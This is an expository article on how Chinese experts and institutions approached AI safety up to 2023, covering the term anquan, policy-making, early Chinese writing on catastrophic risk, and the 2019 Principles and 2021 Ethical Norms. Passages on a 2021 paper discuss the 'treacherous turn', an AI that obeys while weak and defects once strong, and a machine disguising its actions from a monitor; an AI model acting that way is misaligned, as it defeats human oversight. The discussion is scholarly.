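# Chinese AI safety experts and China's part in the international talks of 2023

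## Terms, institutions and how expert advice reaches the Chinese state

In the autumn of 2023, Chinese specialists took part in two meetings in England on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In October, several Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met Western colleagues at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire, and signed a joint statement on reducing those dangers. The Chinese government sent a vice minister of science and technology to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where on 1 November it joined 27 other countries and the European Union in a declaration. What had prepared the Chinese side to take part, and how free were its participants to say what they themselves thought?

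Diplomats classify such meetings by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. Track 2 talks are about state policy, between people who hold no government office, such as professors, retired ministers and think-tank staff. If serving officials also take part, the talks are track 1.5. Bletchley was track 1 and Ditchley was track 2. China and the United Kingdom have since held a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, also track 1, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #21*. The labels fit China a little awkwardly, because a professor who holds no office may still work for a state university and advise a ministry.

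Both meetings dealt with catastrophic risk, the risk that misuse of AI or loss of human control over it causes very large-scale harm, up to human extinction. The concern is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nobody has settled how likely such harm is. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that AI scientists disagree about whether and when powerful systems could threaten humanity. He adds that some people in AI policy see the whole subject as a distraction from existing harms, such as biased sentencing algorithms.

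Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, found the same disagreement in China. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, the computer scientist Gao Wen described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, argued there that research urgently needed to shift toward safety. In a 2025 DigiChina *Forum* on the Chinese leadership's latest statements about AI, Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, still called the safety camp a minority in Chinese technology policy, though one gaining ground.

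### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English speakers in the field mostly use "AI safety" for preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, and "AI security" for protecting AI systems from attack. Chinese officials use *anquan* for all of these, and also for national security and "content security", which means keeping forbidden material offline. Sheehan and some other analysts therefore write "safety/security" when the context does not make clear which is meant.

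Translators have rendered *anquan* as both "secure" and "safe" in a phrase used by Xi Jinping. In October 2018 Xi, China's president and party leader, told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that AI must be *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控). The last two words mean "reliable" and "controllable". *Translation* (2018), from DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy into English, uses "secure" for the first. A year earlier, DigiChina had published a translation of a government plan in which the same formula was translated as "safe, reliable, and controllable". When Xi repeated the phrase in 2025, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, chose "safe". DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, added a note that "secure" was also possible.

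Wagner and Zhou cite the 2018 speech as evidence that Chinese leaders have talked about AI safety for years. Sheehan, however, thinks senior leaders used the phrase mainly to refer to national security and sovereign control over the technology, and much less to whether the systems themselves would behave as intended. In an interview with Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, he said that when the party spoke of *anquan* in connection with AI, it mostly meant ideology, political stability and online content. These two readings differ somewhat, but neither gives much weight to the risk of losing control of AI systems.

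The 2018 text seems to support Sheehan's reading. Xi mentioned national security in the same sentence as the phrase, and elsewhere in the speech he wanted core AI technologies held firmly in China's own hands. Sheehan thinks the official meaning changed only later. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, and made the call in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety and biosafety.

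The older sense is still in use. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI still diverge fundamentally. *Translation Snapshot*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews China's safety and security standards for generative AI as they stood in December 2025 and traces them to the leadership's concern about output the party finds objectionable. So when a Chinese official signs a text on "AI safety", an English reader cannot tell from the signature alone which dangers the official has in mind.

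### The 2017 plan and the two agencies

The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It is mainly an industrial strategy. The State Council wanted China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. But the plan also includes a timetable for governance, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives in English. China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, the beginnings of a body of AI law and an ability to assess and control AI safety/security by 2025, and a more complete system of law and ethics by 2030.

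The drafters listed lost jobs, violations of privacy, trouble for existing law and strain in international relations as risks. They told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. They did not list catastrophe, but they came closer to it in a passage where the State Council promised to take an active part in global AI governance and to study shared international problems, the first example being "robot alienation". The Chinese term, *yihua* (异化), suggests a thing turning into something foreign to what it was. The drafters did not explain it, so the term alone is weak evidence that they had loss of control in mind. The promise to join in global governance is much clearer, and the State Council made it six years before Bletchley.

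The State Council put an office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which steers state research programmes, in charge of carrying out the plan. MOST then produced soft law, meaning principles and guidance without penalties. In 2019 it set up an expert committee on AI governance, which published principles that year and ethical norms in 2021. The ministry also drafted a wider document on the ethics of science and technology, which the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in March 2022. Sheehan told Colville that before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, MOST was the only part of the government to refer to loss of human control over AI.

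Binding rules came from a different agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC dates from 2014 and belongs to both the party and the government, and its central task has always been to control what people see online. Its first AI-related regulation, in force since March 2022, governs the algorithms that recommend news, videos and goods. Platforms must manually adjust lists of trending topics to fit "mainstream value orientations", and providers whose algorithms can sway public opinion must register them with the government and assess their safety/security. Its second regulation covers "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The CAC finalised it on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, and within five months had also published draft rules for chatbots.

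All of these rules use the word *anquan*, but according to Sheehan, the assessments in the first two served to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. At the start of 2023, the ministry whose advisers wrote about human control had co-signed neither of the binding regulations, and the agency that wrote them was concerned with issues other than human control.

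### Sheehan's policy funnel

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) offers a model of how a professor's idea gets into a rule, which he calls the policy funnel. He built it by breaking finished regulations into their terms and requirements and tracing each one to its origin through state media, scholarship, company reports and conversations with people involved.

The funnel has four layers. At the top are real-world roots, the events and conditions that create a demand for policy and limit what it may cost. ChatGPT's success was one such root for the 2023 draft rules on generative AI. Next come Xi Jinping and party ideology, which determine what counts as a problem. Sheehan thinks that Xi did not decide everything himself on AI rules, at least up to mid-2023, contrary to what many foreigners assume. State media had not credited Xi with directing the regulations,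 as they often do in other policy areas, and the texts lacked the uncompromising manner of his personal interventions. Xi did set a direction, and nobody would propose anything that contradicted his stated wishes.

Sheehan calls the third layer the world of ideas, where scholars, AI scientists, think-tank analysts, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over what the problem is and what to do about it. Xue Lan and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing were among those who stood out to him. The university's Institute for AI International Governance had studied how other countries regulate algorithms. The last layer is the party and state bureaucracies, where rival agencies turn proposals into legal text. Sheehan compares the movement of proposals to pinball, since they do not pass neatly down from one layer to the next.

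Academics take part in the third layer, through public debate, and again in the fourth, when officials start drafting. The CAC knows how to police content but has less in-house knowledge of AI and the law around it. When its staff first met companies to go over their registry filings, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that the companies resorted to metaphors. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, found that officials may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Some experts only comment, while others draft parts of the text, sometimes as members of a formal drafting group. Which experts are consulted depends partly on which of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus leads the work and whom the head of that bureau already knows. The draft then goes to the other bureaus and ministries, to the public for comment, and back to the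 ministries.

One clause in the regulation on recommendation algorithms shows how academic research can reach Chinese policymakers. It requires companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, and has no obvious connection to censorship. Sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had spent years surveying food-delivery riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their research for a long article about riders who ran red lights, and sometimes died, trying to meet delivery times set by an algorithm. The article went viral and state media took up the cause. Within a year the CAC had put the protections into its draft. Advisers who had worked on the regulation told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason, which is stronger evidence of influence than a similarity between the texts would be. This kind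 of influence has limits, however, and the police continued to detain riders who organised strikes.

A few scientists also speak to the leadership directly. Gao Wen, then a professor at Peking University, gave the expert lecture at the Politburo session of October 2018. That same year Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured to the Standing Committee of China's legislature (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). It is hard to know what such lectures achieve. The scholar Yiyi Lu, whom DigiChina quotes, observed in 2007 that Politburo sessions also send signals to lower officials and polish the leaders' image.

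### Why professors rather than company heads

In the United States, technology executives often dominate the debate on AI policy. In China, Sheehan writes, academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. The committee that advises on the 2017 plan fits this pattern. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* records that at least 17 of the committee's 27 original members, including its head, Pan Yunhe, were academicians (members of one of China's two national academies for science and engineering).

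Part of the reason is surely that the universities have expertise that the state lacks. Another is that recent events had given executives good reason to leave public argument about regulation to others. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his news app needed no editor-in-chief and should not instil values in its users. The party's newspaper rebuked the idea within weeks. By April 2018 the CAC had ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks, and Zhang had apologised in public. In late 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, gave a defiant speech, and the authorities cancelled the stock-market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group.

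Companies tend to exert influence through research. In 2020 Tencent's in-house policy institute published a report that proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement for "deepfake", and the CAC later used the term in its regulation. Sheehan could not establish how the term got there. The move may have backfired, because the regulators also adopted Tencent's much broader definition.

Professors can speak more freely than executives, but few of the people in Sheehan's third layer will argue against the party's ideology, and how far they can go depends on how sensitive the subject is. On Taiwan they can say almost nothing. Sheehan thinks AI regulation was unusually open to debate in 2023, perhaps because it was technical and new and no ministry or state company yet had interests to defend.

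Sheehan's model may not explain the decision to send a vice minister to a foreign summit that autumn, because he derived it from rules about online content inside China. Much of the process he describes also takes place behind closed doors. In the interview with Colville, he said that the leadership's approach changed with the final rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, two months before Ditchley. From then on, he said, the Politburo and the Central Committee wanted to be more directly involved in AI governance because they had come to see it as a matter of national power and geopolitical position.

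## Chinese-language writing on catastrophic AI risk before ChatGPT

Chinese scientists and philosophers had been writing about machines that might escape human control for almost eight years when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wrote mostly for Chinese readers, so their texts are better evidence of what they believed. In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Karson Elmgren doubts that such statements are a show for foreigners, because most of those he collected appeared in Chinese on local platforms and nobody promoted them in English. He suspects, however, that some experts take up the subject to place themselves among the world's far-sighted technologists, and he thinks this is more likely when their engagement is recent and superficial. That suspicion applies less to people who wrote before 2023, when the subject became fashionable.

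### Huang Tiejun's "superbrain"

Some early warnings reached Chinese readers from abroad. In June 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said on American television that AI might become a real danger in the not too distant future. Days later, *Where Is the "Evolution" of Robots Stuck?* (2014), a *Science and Technology Daily* feature on what robots still could not do, opened with his remark and compared it to films in which robots rule the world.

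Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who later headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), took the idea more seriously. In an article published in the newspaper *China Reading Weekly* on 7 January 2015, he asked whether humans could build a "superbrain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. According to Elmgren, he saw no fundamental barrier to approximating the brain in physical devices or in simulation. Data for machine learning were accumulating, and electronic components could in principle be smaller and faster than nerve cells. A machine could also run without rest, cooperate with any number of others, and repeatedly improve its own design, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

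Huang thought technology was progressing exponentially, and he expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass humans. He did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to do every kind of intellectual task, until around 2045.

Huang thought a superbrain might be less narrow-minded than people, and that humanity could overcome its physical limits and merge into a grander course of evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that nobody could yet say whether "angels or devils" were coming. He ended with a line from Alan Turing, translated into Classical Chinese, about how much there is to do in the short distance we can see ahead. In 2015, then, Huang already accepted recursive self-improvement, the central premise of the best-known argument that AI will end in catastrophe, but he did not conclude that catastrophe would follow.

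Many more people probably came across the idea through social media. Wang (2015) reported in *Singularity Theory* that an American blog post on superintelligence by Tim Urban appeared in Chinese in February 2015 and circulated widely on the messaging app WeChat, as a trilogy offering the "strongest" case that AI was reaching the singularity. The singularity is a supposed moment when machines become more intelligent than humans and transform society. Urban concluded that the birth of a superintelligence would be like an all-powerful god arriving, and that the question was whether the god would be kind.

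Wang, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was annoyed, and pointed out that Urban had studied politics, ran a commercial blog and drew his graphs by hand without real data. In the subtitle of his column, Wang asked whether singularity theory was science or junk. The column suggests that the argument had a large Chinese audience early on, and that a specialist who repeated it risked looking foolish to his colleagues.

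### Does a dangerous machine need to be conscious?

In July 2017 the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a talk in Beijing. The engineer Liu Dingyi recalled him predicting that organic humans would gradually disappear and that people already alive would see an inorganic species move to Mars. Liu asked the scholar Yu Hai about this in an exchange published by the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao* (2017). Yu replied that machines had intelligence but no consciousness, and that Harari's prediction could come true only if they acquired it. He said no one could foretell whether engineers would ever give a machine something like a human heart, but he trusted that future humans would not let their own creation wipe them out.

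Liu Feng gave a similar answer at a public science forum, SELF (2018), when an audience member asked whether the internet might become self-aware. He said that science had not solved the basic problems of consciousness and that connecting enough nodes would not produce it. He compared some of the fears to those of the man of Qi in a Chinese fable, who worries that the sky will fall.

Neither man addressed the version of the argument that Western researchers usually defend. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell worry about a system that pursues a badly chosen goal very competently, whether or not it feels anything. Part of the confusion may come from the usual Chinese term for AGI, *qiang rengong zhineng* (强人工智能), literally "strong AI". In English, "strong AI" originally meant a machine that really has a mind. Chinese authors who use the Chinese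 term often treat consciousness and general ability as the same thing.

### Zhou Zhihua's case for leaving strong AI alone

The computer scientist Zhou Zhihua was worried enough about strong AI to advise researchers not to try to build it. He gave this advice in a two-page essay in the January 2018 issue of the *Communications of the China Computer Federation*, the magazine of the country's main computing society. According to *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), he argued that all recent progress had come from weak AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and that mainstream researchers had never aimed to build strong AI.

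Huang answered in the February issue, also in two pages. He held that humanity could not confine itself to weak AI, that the evolution of intelligence was unstoppable, and that the mystery of consciousness was among the ultimate scientific questions still waiting for an answer. (Huang was one of Liu and colleagues, so this account of Zhou's argument comes partly from his opponent.)

Zhou and Huang disagreed mainly about whether scientists can decline to build something, and less about the danger. The government could have followed Zhou's advice at the time without giving up much, since an industry worth a trillion yuan could grow on face recognition, translation and other weak AI. The advice would be much harder to follow now that several Chinese companies and laboratories openly pursue general systems. Huang's view has been the better forecast, but that does not make him right about what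 scientists should have done.

### Philosophers on superintelligence

The same year, Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a long essay on near and distant worries about AI. Jeffrey Ding introduced it to English readers in *ChinAI Newsletter #14* and asked in his headline whether Zhao was "the Bostrom of China". A professor of political philosophy told Ding that Zhao was very influential.

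Zhao's short-term worries were unemployment, people growing estranged from each other, AI weapons, and self-driving cars that must choose whom to harm. His long-term worry was superintelligence, which he considered a risk to human existence. To make it safe, he proposed that the world first have practically unlimited energy, for example from very efficient solar power, so that humans and machines would have no reason to fight over resources. He also proposed that engineers build in a kind of bomb that would destroy an AI system if it tried to alter its own program.

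The second proposal directly targets recursive self-improvement, the step on which Huang had based his hopes. It has an obvious weakness, since a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity might also be able to disarm the bomb.

As well as engineering safeguards, Zhao wanted a new politics based on *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", an old Chinese idea that he had reworked into a theory of a world order with no outsiders. Presumably he thought a safeguard would be of little use if rival states could leave it out. He returned to the subject in a short 2022 book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, which Xuejian Zhou reviewed for an English-speaking philosophical audience.

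Other philosophers mentioned the danger but did not pursue it. Han Shuifa (2019), who taught at Peking University, wrote in *Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even destroy humanity. He was more interested in how AI and gene editing were changing human nature. He remained confident because he thought people who invent and improve such technologies also raise their own intellectual powers. He also thought humanity must from now on consciously direct its own evolution.

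Yuan gave a Marxist answer in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* He argued that the benefits and risks of AI both come from how people apply it, which ultimately depends on the mode of production, Marx's term for the way a society organises work and ownership. If Yuan is right, the remedy for dangerous AI is a better economic system. He leaves little room for Zhao's worry that a machine could be dangerous under any system.

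### The 2021 paper by Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and colleagues

In June 2021 Liu and six colleagues, with Huang and Gao Wen named last, published one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of AGI and its dangers. The paper came out of a Chinese Academy of Engineering advisory project on AI *anquan* and *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", the official phrase for technology that does not leave China dependent on foreigners.

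Gao's authorship gave the paper political weight. He directed a major AI laboratory, was a dean at Peking University and sat on several high-level government advisory bodies on science. According to Sheehan, he was the only scientist who had lectured the Politburo on AI as of August 2024. Sheehan did not find the paper's arguments especially novel, however.

Liu and colleagues write in their conclusion that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, the result will by default inevitably be catastrophic. An intelligence explosion might result from recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs a better version of itself, that version is also better at design, and within a short time humans can no longer follow. They explain the threshold with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, which they took from *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark. Human abilities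 form a landscape in which the hardest tasks for a computer are the highest ground, and the sea slowly rises over it as AI improves. The critical point comes when the water covers the task of designing AI.

They recommended that humanity set the starting conditions, rather than stop, so that the explosion stays under control and yields a result people want or can at least accept. Bostrom poses the problem in very similar terms in *Superintelligence*, which they cite repeatedly elsewhere in the paper. The sentence about catastrophe is therefore good evidence that senior Chinese scientists had read Bostrom and were willing to sign their names to his conclusion, but weaker evidence that they had reached it by themselves. It also does not mean they thought the danger was close, and Gao was still calling AGI a distant possibility in 2024.

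Liu and colleagues name three sources of risk. The first is that people cannot interpret the models. Their example is a diagnostic system built on brain-like hardware. Doctors could estimate its reliability from statistics, but they would not know which facts about a patient led to the diagnosis, or whether a pattern of noise could change it. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware. They cite a European rocket that failed because a number was too long for its computer, and the American "flash crash", in which, by their figure, faulty assumptions in trading software caused losses of over a trillion dollars. The third is that nobody may be able to control a machine with an autonomous consciousness, which could write the rules of its own evolution and far outpace its makers.

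Elmgren notes that these correspond roughly to three categories Western safety researchers were already using. Interpretability belongs to assurance, the ability to understand and check what a system is doing. Unreliable algorithms and hardware fall under robustness, a system's ability to keep working under unexpected conditions or attack. He pairs uncontrollable consciousness with specification, the problem of giving a system the goals its designers intend.

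This last match is the loosest, because a specification failure requires only a poorly stated goal, not consciousness or rebellion. The paper does describe such a failure elsewhere, with a hypothetical AI that is supposed to keep people smiling and does it by stimulating their facial muscles. The example is originally Bostrom's.

They propose three remedies for the research stage. Scientists should make models interpretable, with the help of neuroscience, mathematics and meta-learning (methods for learning how to learn). Scientists should also constrain the system's basic values. Because nobody can read those values in the code, explicit rules would forbid particular actions, and a separate monitor would watch the sequence of actions and interrupt the system when it strayed. Finally, scientists should standardise model components, training methods, datasets and safety requirements.

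For the stage when AGI is in use, the authors also list better detection of deepfakes, international cooperation, the training of more specialists, and Bostrom's four ways of giving a superintelligence harmless motives. One of the four is to write down rules for it, but they doubt that anyone could draft rules for every situation and get them right the first time.

The authors borrow from Bostrom the idea of the "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys while it is weak and stops once it is strong. They conclude that good behaviour in early tests does not show that a system will be reliable later. Their proposed monitor, which judges actions, faces a similar difficulty if the machine can make its actions look harmless, and they do not say how to overcome it.

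Elmgren calls the paper meandering and finds parts of it incoherent. In his clearest example, the authors list autonomous consciousness as their third source of risk, but in the section on interpretability they want meta-learning to help AGI develop it as humans do. The Chinese text supports his criticism, since it uses the same term, *zizhu yishi* (自主意识), in both places. He also objects that meta-learning would not lead to more interpretable models, because a general learning mechanism might be harder to understand than many narrow ones.

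His other example is about loading human values into a machine. The authors first call evolutionary algorithms, which generate random rules and keep those that score well, a possibly feasible way to do this. A paragraph later they write that reproducing the way humans acquired their values would be extremely difficult, and that the mechanism would only work in a complete simulation of a human brain. Elmgren reads this as a ramble rather than a serious research proposal. The jump probably comes from their use of Bostrom, who discusses several methods of loading values one by one, each with its own defects. The authors seem to have condensed his list into continuous prose and blurred the methods together.

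Huang has kept returning to the subject since. Elmgren reports that Huang distinguishes sudden dangers, like the first atomic bomb, which alarm everyone at once, from slow ones, like pollution from chemical fertiliser, which are harder to measure. He counts the flood of poor machine-written text among the slow ones. He has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted it would happen. When an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether progress and safety were in conflict, he answered that one should not blunt a spear because it is too sharp but build a stronger shield. He remains hopeful, as he was in 2015, and still describes AGI as a future guardian of human civilisation.

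### Zhang Bo on control already lost

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University approached the problem through the flaws of existing systems. He helped found the university's AI research group in 1978, and many regard him as one of the founders of the field in China. In *Toward the Third Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) divided the history of AI into a first generation, which used symbols and rules written by people, and a second, which used neural networks trained on data. They argued that each imitates only one side of the human mind, and that researchers must combine the two to make AI safe, trustworthy and reliable.

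In a speech at the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022, Zhang said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence. Instead, he said in Elmgren's translation, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks already behave in ways their makers can neither explain nor fully control. This claim is less dramatic than the 2021 paper's, but engineers could check it at the time. It also makes loss of control a matter of degree, so people can work on it before superintelligence exists.

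Zhang proposed binding law and supervision by public opinion to counter deliberate misuse. For accidents, he wanted rigorous evaluation, supervision from research to use, and contingency plans. He named deepfake fraud as a serious present danger but dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons.

Zhang has also warned of catastrophe if AI develops a "subjective consciousness", and has said that humans would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He thinks no technique can make a machine both intelligent and completely obedient, because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. Elmgren notes that Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security technology, which gives him a commercial reason to stress such problems. His concern is not new, though, since he and his co-authors were already calling for safe and robust AI in 2020.

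### Readers, translations and borrowed ideas

By 2022 a Chinese reader could follow most of the Western argument in translation. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Chinese in 2015, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in 2018 and Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2020, followed by *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, worked for some of these authors. Specialists did not depend on the translations, and Liu and colleagues cite the English editions of Bostrom and Tegmark.

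Policy analysts also knew of the debate. A white paper on AI security from a leading Chinese think tank, which DigiChina published in English in February 2019, traces public concern from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 to Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017.

Chinese writers took almost all of their account of how machines would escape control from English-language books, including the intelligence explosion, the treacherous turn and the list of possible safeguards. They were more original about causes and remedies. Zhao's *tianxia* and Yuan's mode of production have no close Western counterpart in this debate, and Zhang devised the three generations of AI himself. Huang's belief that AGI would come from copying the brain was unusual, though some researchers abroad shared it. None of these ideas has become a standard part of the international discussion. The borrowed ideas made it easier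 for Chinese and Western scientists to understand each other when they met in 2023, because both sides had learned them from the same books.

The subject remained marginal within China. Liu and colleagues complained in 2021 that Chinese academics and companies concentrated on developing AI and gave little attention to AGI safety. The journal's website has recorded almost 24,000 visits to their paper but no citations. These counts are unreliable, and many of the visits may have come after foreign analysts began to quote the paper in 2023. Before 2023, neither of China's two leading AI conferences had held a session devoted to risks from frontier AI.

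Sheehan also writes that extreme risks were marginal in both technical and policy debate until ChatGPT. The first hint of the concern he found in policy came in September 2021, three months after the paper, when MOST's expert committee asked in its ethical norms that AI always remain under human control. The timing is consistent with the paper having influenced the norms, but he does not claim that it did.

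## The government's AI governance expert committee

Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University, chairs the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee. DigiChina reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) set up the committee in March 2019 to research policy recommendations and identify areas for international cooperation. Liu (2019) dates the founding to February in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN. In September 2021, the committee asked that AI always remain under human control.

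According to the official notice that accompanied its first document, the committee was founded by the office that carries out the 2017 plan. MOST runs that office, but 15 ministries and commissions have representatives in it, so the committee does not formally belong to MOST alone. This is presumably why it may call itself "national".

DigiChina names seven members. Four worked at universities: Xue at Tsinghua, Li Renhan at Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun at Peking University, and the political scientist Gao Qiqi at the East China University of Political Science and Law. Zeng Yi came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), Zhou Bowen from the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi from Megvii, which makes face-recognition software. Huang had written in 2015 that a machine might surpass the human brain, so at least one member had already discussed superintelligence publicly.

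This body is easy to confuse with the Strategic Advisory Committee, a group of 27 people, mostly academicians, under Pan Yunhe. MOST announced that committee on 15 November 2017 and wanted its advice on "major deployments" in AI, according to CSET. Min Wanli, one of its five members from industry, told a business newspaper that it was to give the government strategic guidance, particularly on the AI industry. Xue's committee instead deals with law, ethics and social effects. Xue is the only person who was an original member of both.

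Apart from the advisory committee's first meeting, CSET found only one event in the Chinese press that the whole committee had attended, a work conference on 15 February 2019. The office that founded Xue's committee held the conference and may have decided there to create that committee, which would explain why sources give two different months for its founding.

### The Governance Principles of June 2019

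The new committee's main task for 2019 was to draft a set of principles, and it finished within about three months. According to the notice, the process included an online call for suggestions, repeated discussions among experts and a wider consultation. DigiChina says that Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, reportedly submitted written recommendations for the committee's first meeting. DigiChina does not say whether the committee used them, so Lee's case shows only that a prominent outsider could present views to the committee early on.

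The committee published the result on 17 June, under the subtitle "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence". It contains eight principles:

1. **Harmony and friendliness.** AI should serve human well-being and conform to human values, and nobody should abuse it.
2. **Fairness and justice.** Developers should remove bias and discrimination from data, algorithms and products.
3. **Inclusivity and sharing.** AI should be environmentally friendly, narrow the gaps between regions and help disadvantaged groups adapt. Companies should not monopolise data or platforms.
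4. **Respect for privacy.** People have a right to know what happens to their personal information, to choose, and to withdraw permission they have given.
5. **Safety/security and controllability.** Systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, until people can audit, supervise and trace what they do.
6. **Shared responsibility.** Developers, users and others should know what each of them is answerable for, and should tell people about possible risks.
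7. **Open collaboration.** Countries should work towards an international framework with broad consensus, while fully respecting each other's principles and practices.
8. **Agile governance.** Those in charge should find and resolve risks promptly while promoting innovation, and should keep studying the potential risks of more advanced AI.

Most of this would have been familiar to a European or American reader. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) describes how researchers at BAAI compared more than 20 well-known sets of AI principles. Privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness came up repeatedly. But Zeng pointed to one difference at the launch, telling CGTN that many companies were developing "human-centric" approaches, whereas China wanted to promote harmony between humans and ecology.

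The fifth and eighth principles have the most to do with catastrophic risk. The fifth, *anquan kekong* in Chinese, uses two of the three terms in Xi Jinping's formula of the previous October, which appears in full in the preamble. The principle is more technical than the slogan suggests. The committee wanted AI that withstands interference, and it wanted China to be able to assess and control how safe AI systems are. These aims could apply to the systems of 2019 and do not presuppose superintelligence.

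In the last sentence of the eighth principle, the committee called for continuing research into the potential risks of "more advanced" future AI, to make sure that AI always develops in a direction beneficial to humanity. DigiChina's translation has "beneficial to society", but the Chinese word *renlei* (人类) means humanity. The committee did not name any particular risk, such as loss of control or extinction. Still, this official text treated future AI as a separate subject of concern two years before the Ethical Norms, where Sheehan found his first hint of that concern in Chinese policy.

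The notice does not show who drafted which part, so we can only guess who added the sentence. Huang is an obvious candidate, given what he had written. Zeng is another, because he also worked at BAAI, which had published its own *Beijing AI Principles* on 28 May with a part on long-term planning.

The members hardly mentioned advanced AI when they presented the text. In *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, a report for the state newspaper *China Daily*, Zhang (2019) writes that Xue listed data privacy, machine ethics, AI safety and "deepfake" videos among the new problems. Zeng said that many AI scientists and engineers had no training in judging the long-term social and economic effects of their work. Li was the most relaxed, and said AI was "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think".

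Engineers also could not yet ensure that systems met principles of this kind, as Huang and his two co-authors made clear in their survey. The fifth principle, for example, requires systems to be reliable, but attackers can change a street scene in small ways that a person would not notice, and a self-driving car's software may then overlook pedestrians. Engineers can test for such failures, but they cannot try every possible change.

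The alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system stays within its limits for every possible input. Proving even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The second principle is fairness, which researchers define in several ways. Some of these definitions contradict each other, so a developer who satisfies one may violate another. Wu and colleagues concluded that the techniques needed to apply such principles were not yet mature enough for widespread commercial use.

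### The Ethical Norms of September 2021

The committee published its second document, the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, on 25 September 2021 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference in Beijing. Xue explained in a short interview on his college's website that the committee chose the forum because the document would get the most publicity there. He said China needed such norms because the small problems of a new technology, if ignored, accumulate until the whole of society turns against it and it can develop no further. He compared innovation and governance to two wheels that together move AI forward.

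MOST's announcement describes a process of research, drafting and consultation much like that of 2019. It mentions public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness, but not about loss of control.

The Norms are more detailed than the Principles, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. "Managing" includes writing policy and regulations, so the Norms nominally apply to officials as well as companies. The basic requirements are to advance human welfare, promote fairness, protect privacy, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability, and improve people's understanding of ethics. Under the last requirement, the committee advised people not to underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks.

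The fourth requirement includes a clause on human control. In CSET's English translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), people must have the right to accept or refuse an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, and to shut down an AI system at any time. The next sentence is "Ensure that AI is always under human control." Under the fifth requirement, humans bear ultimate responsibility.

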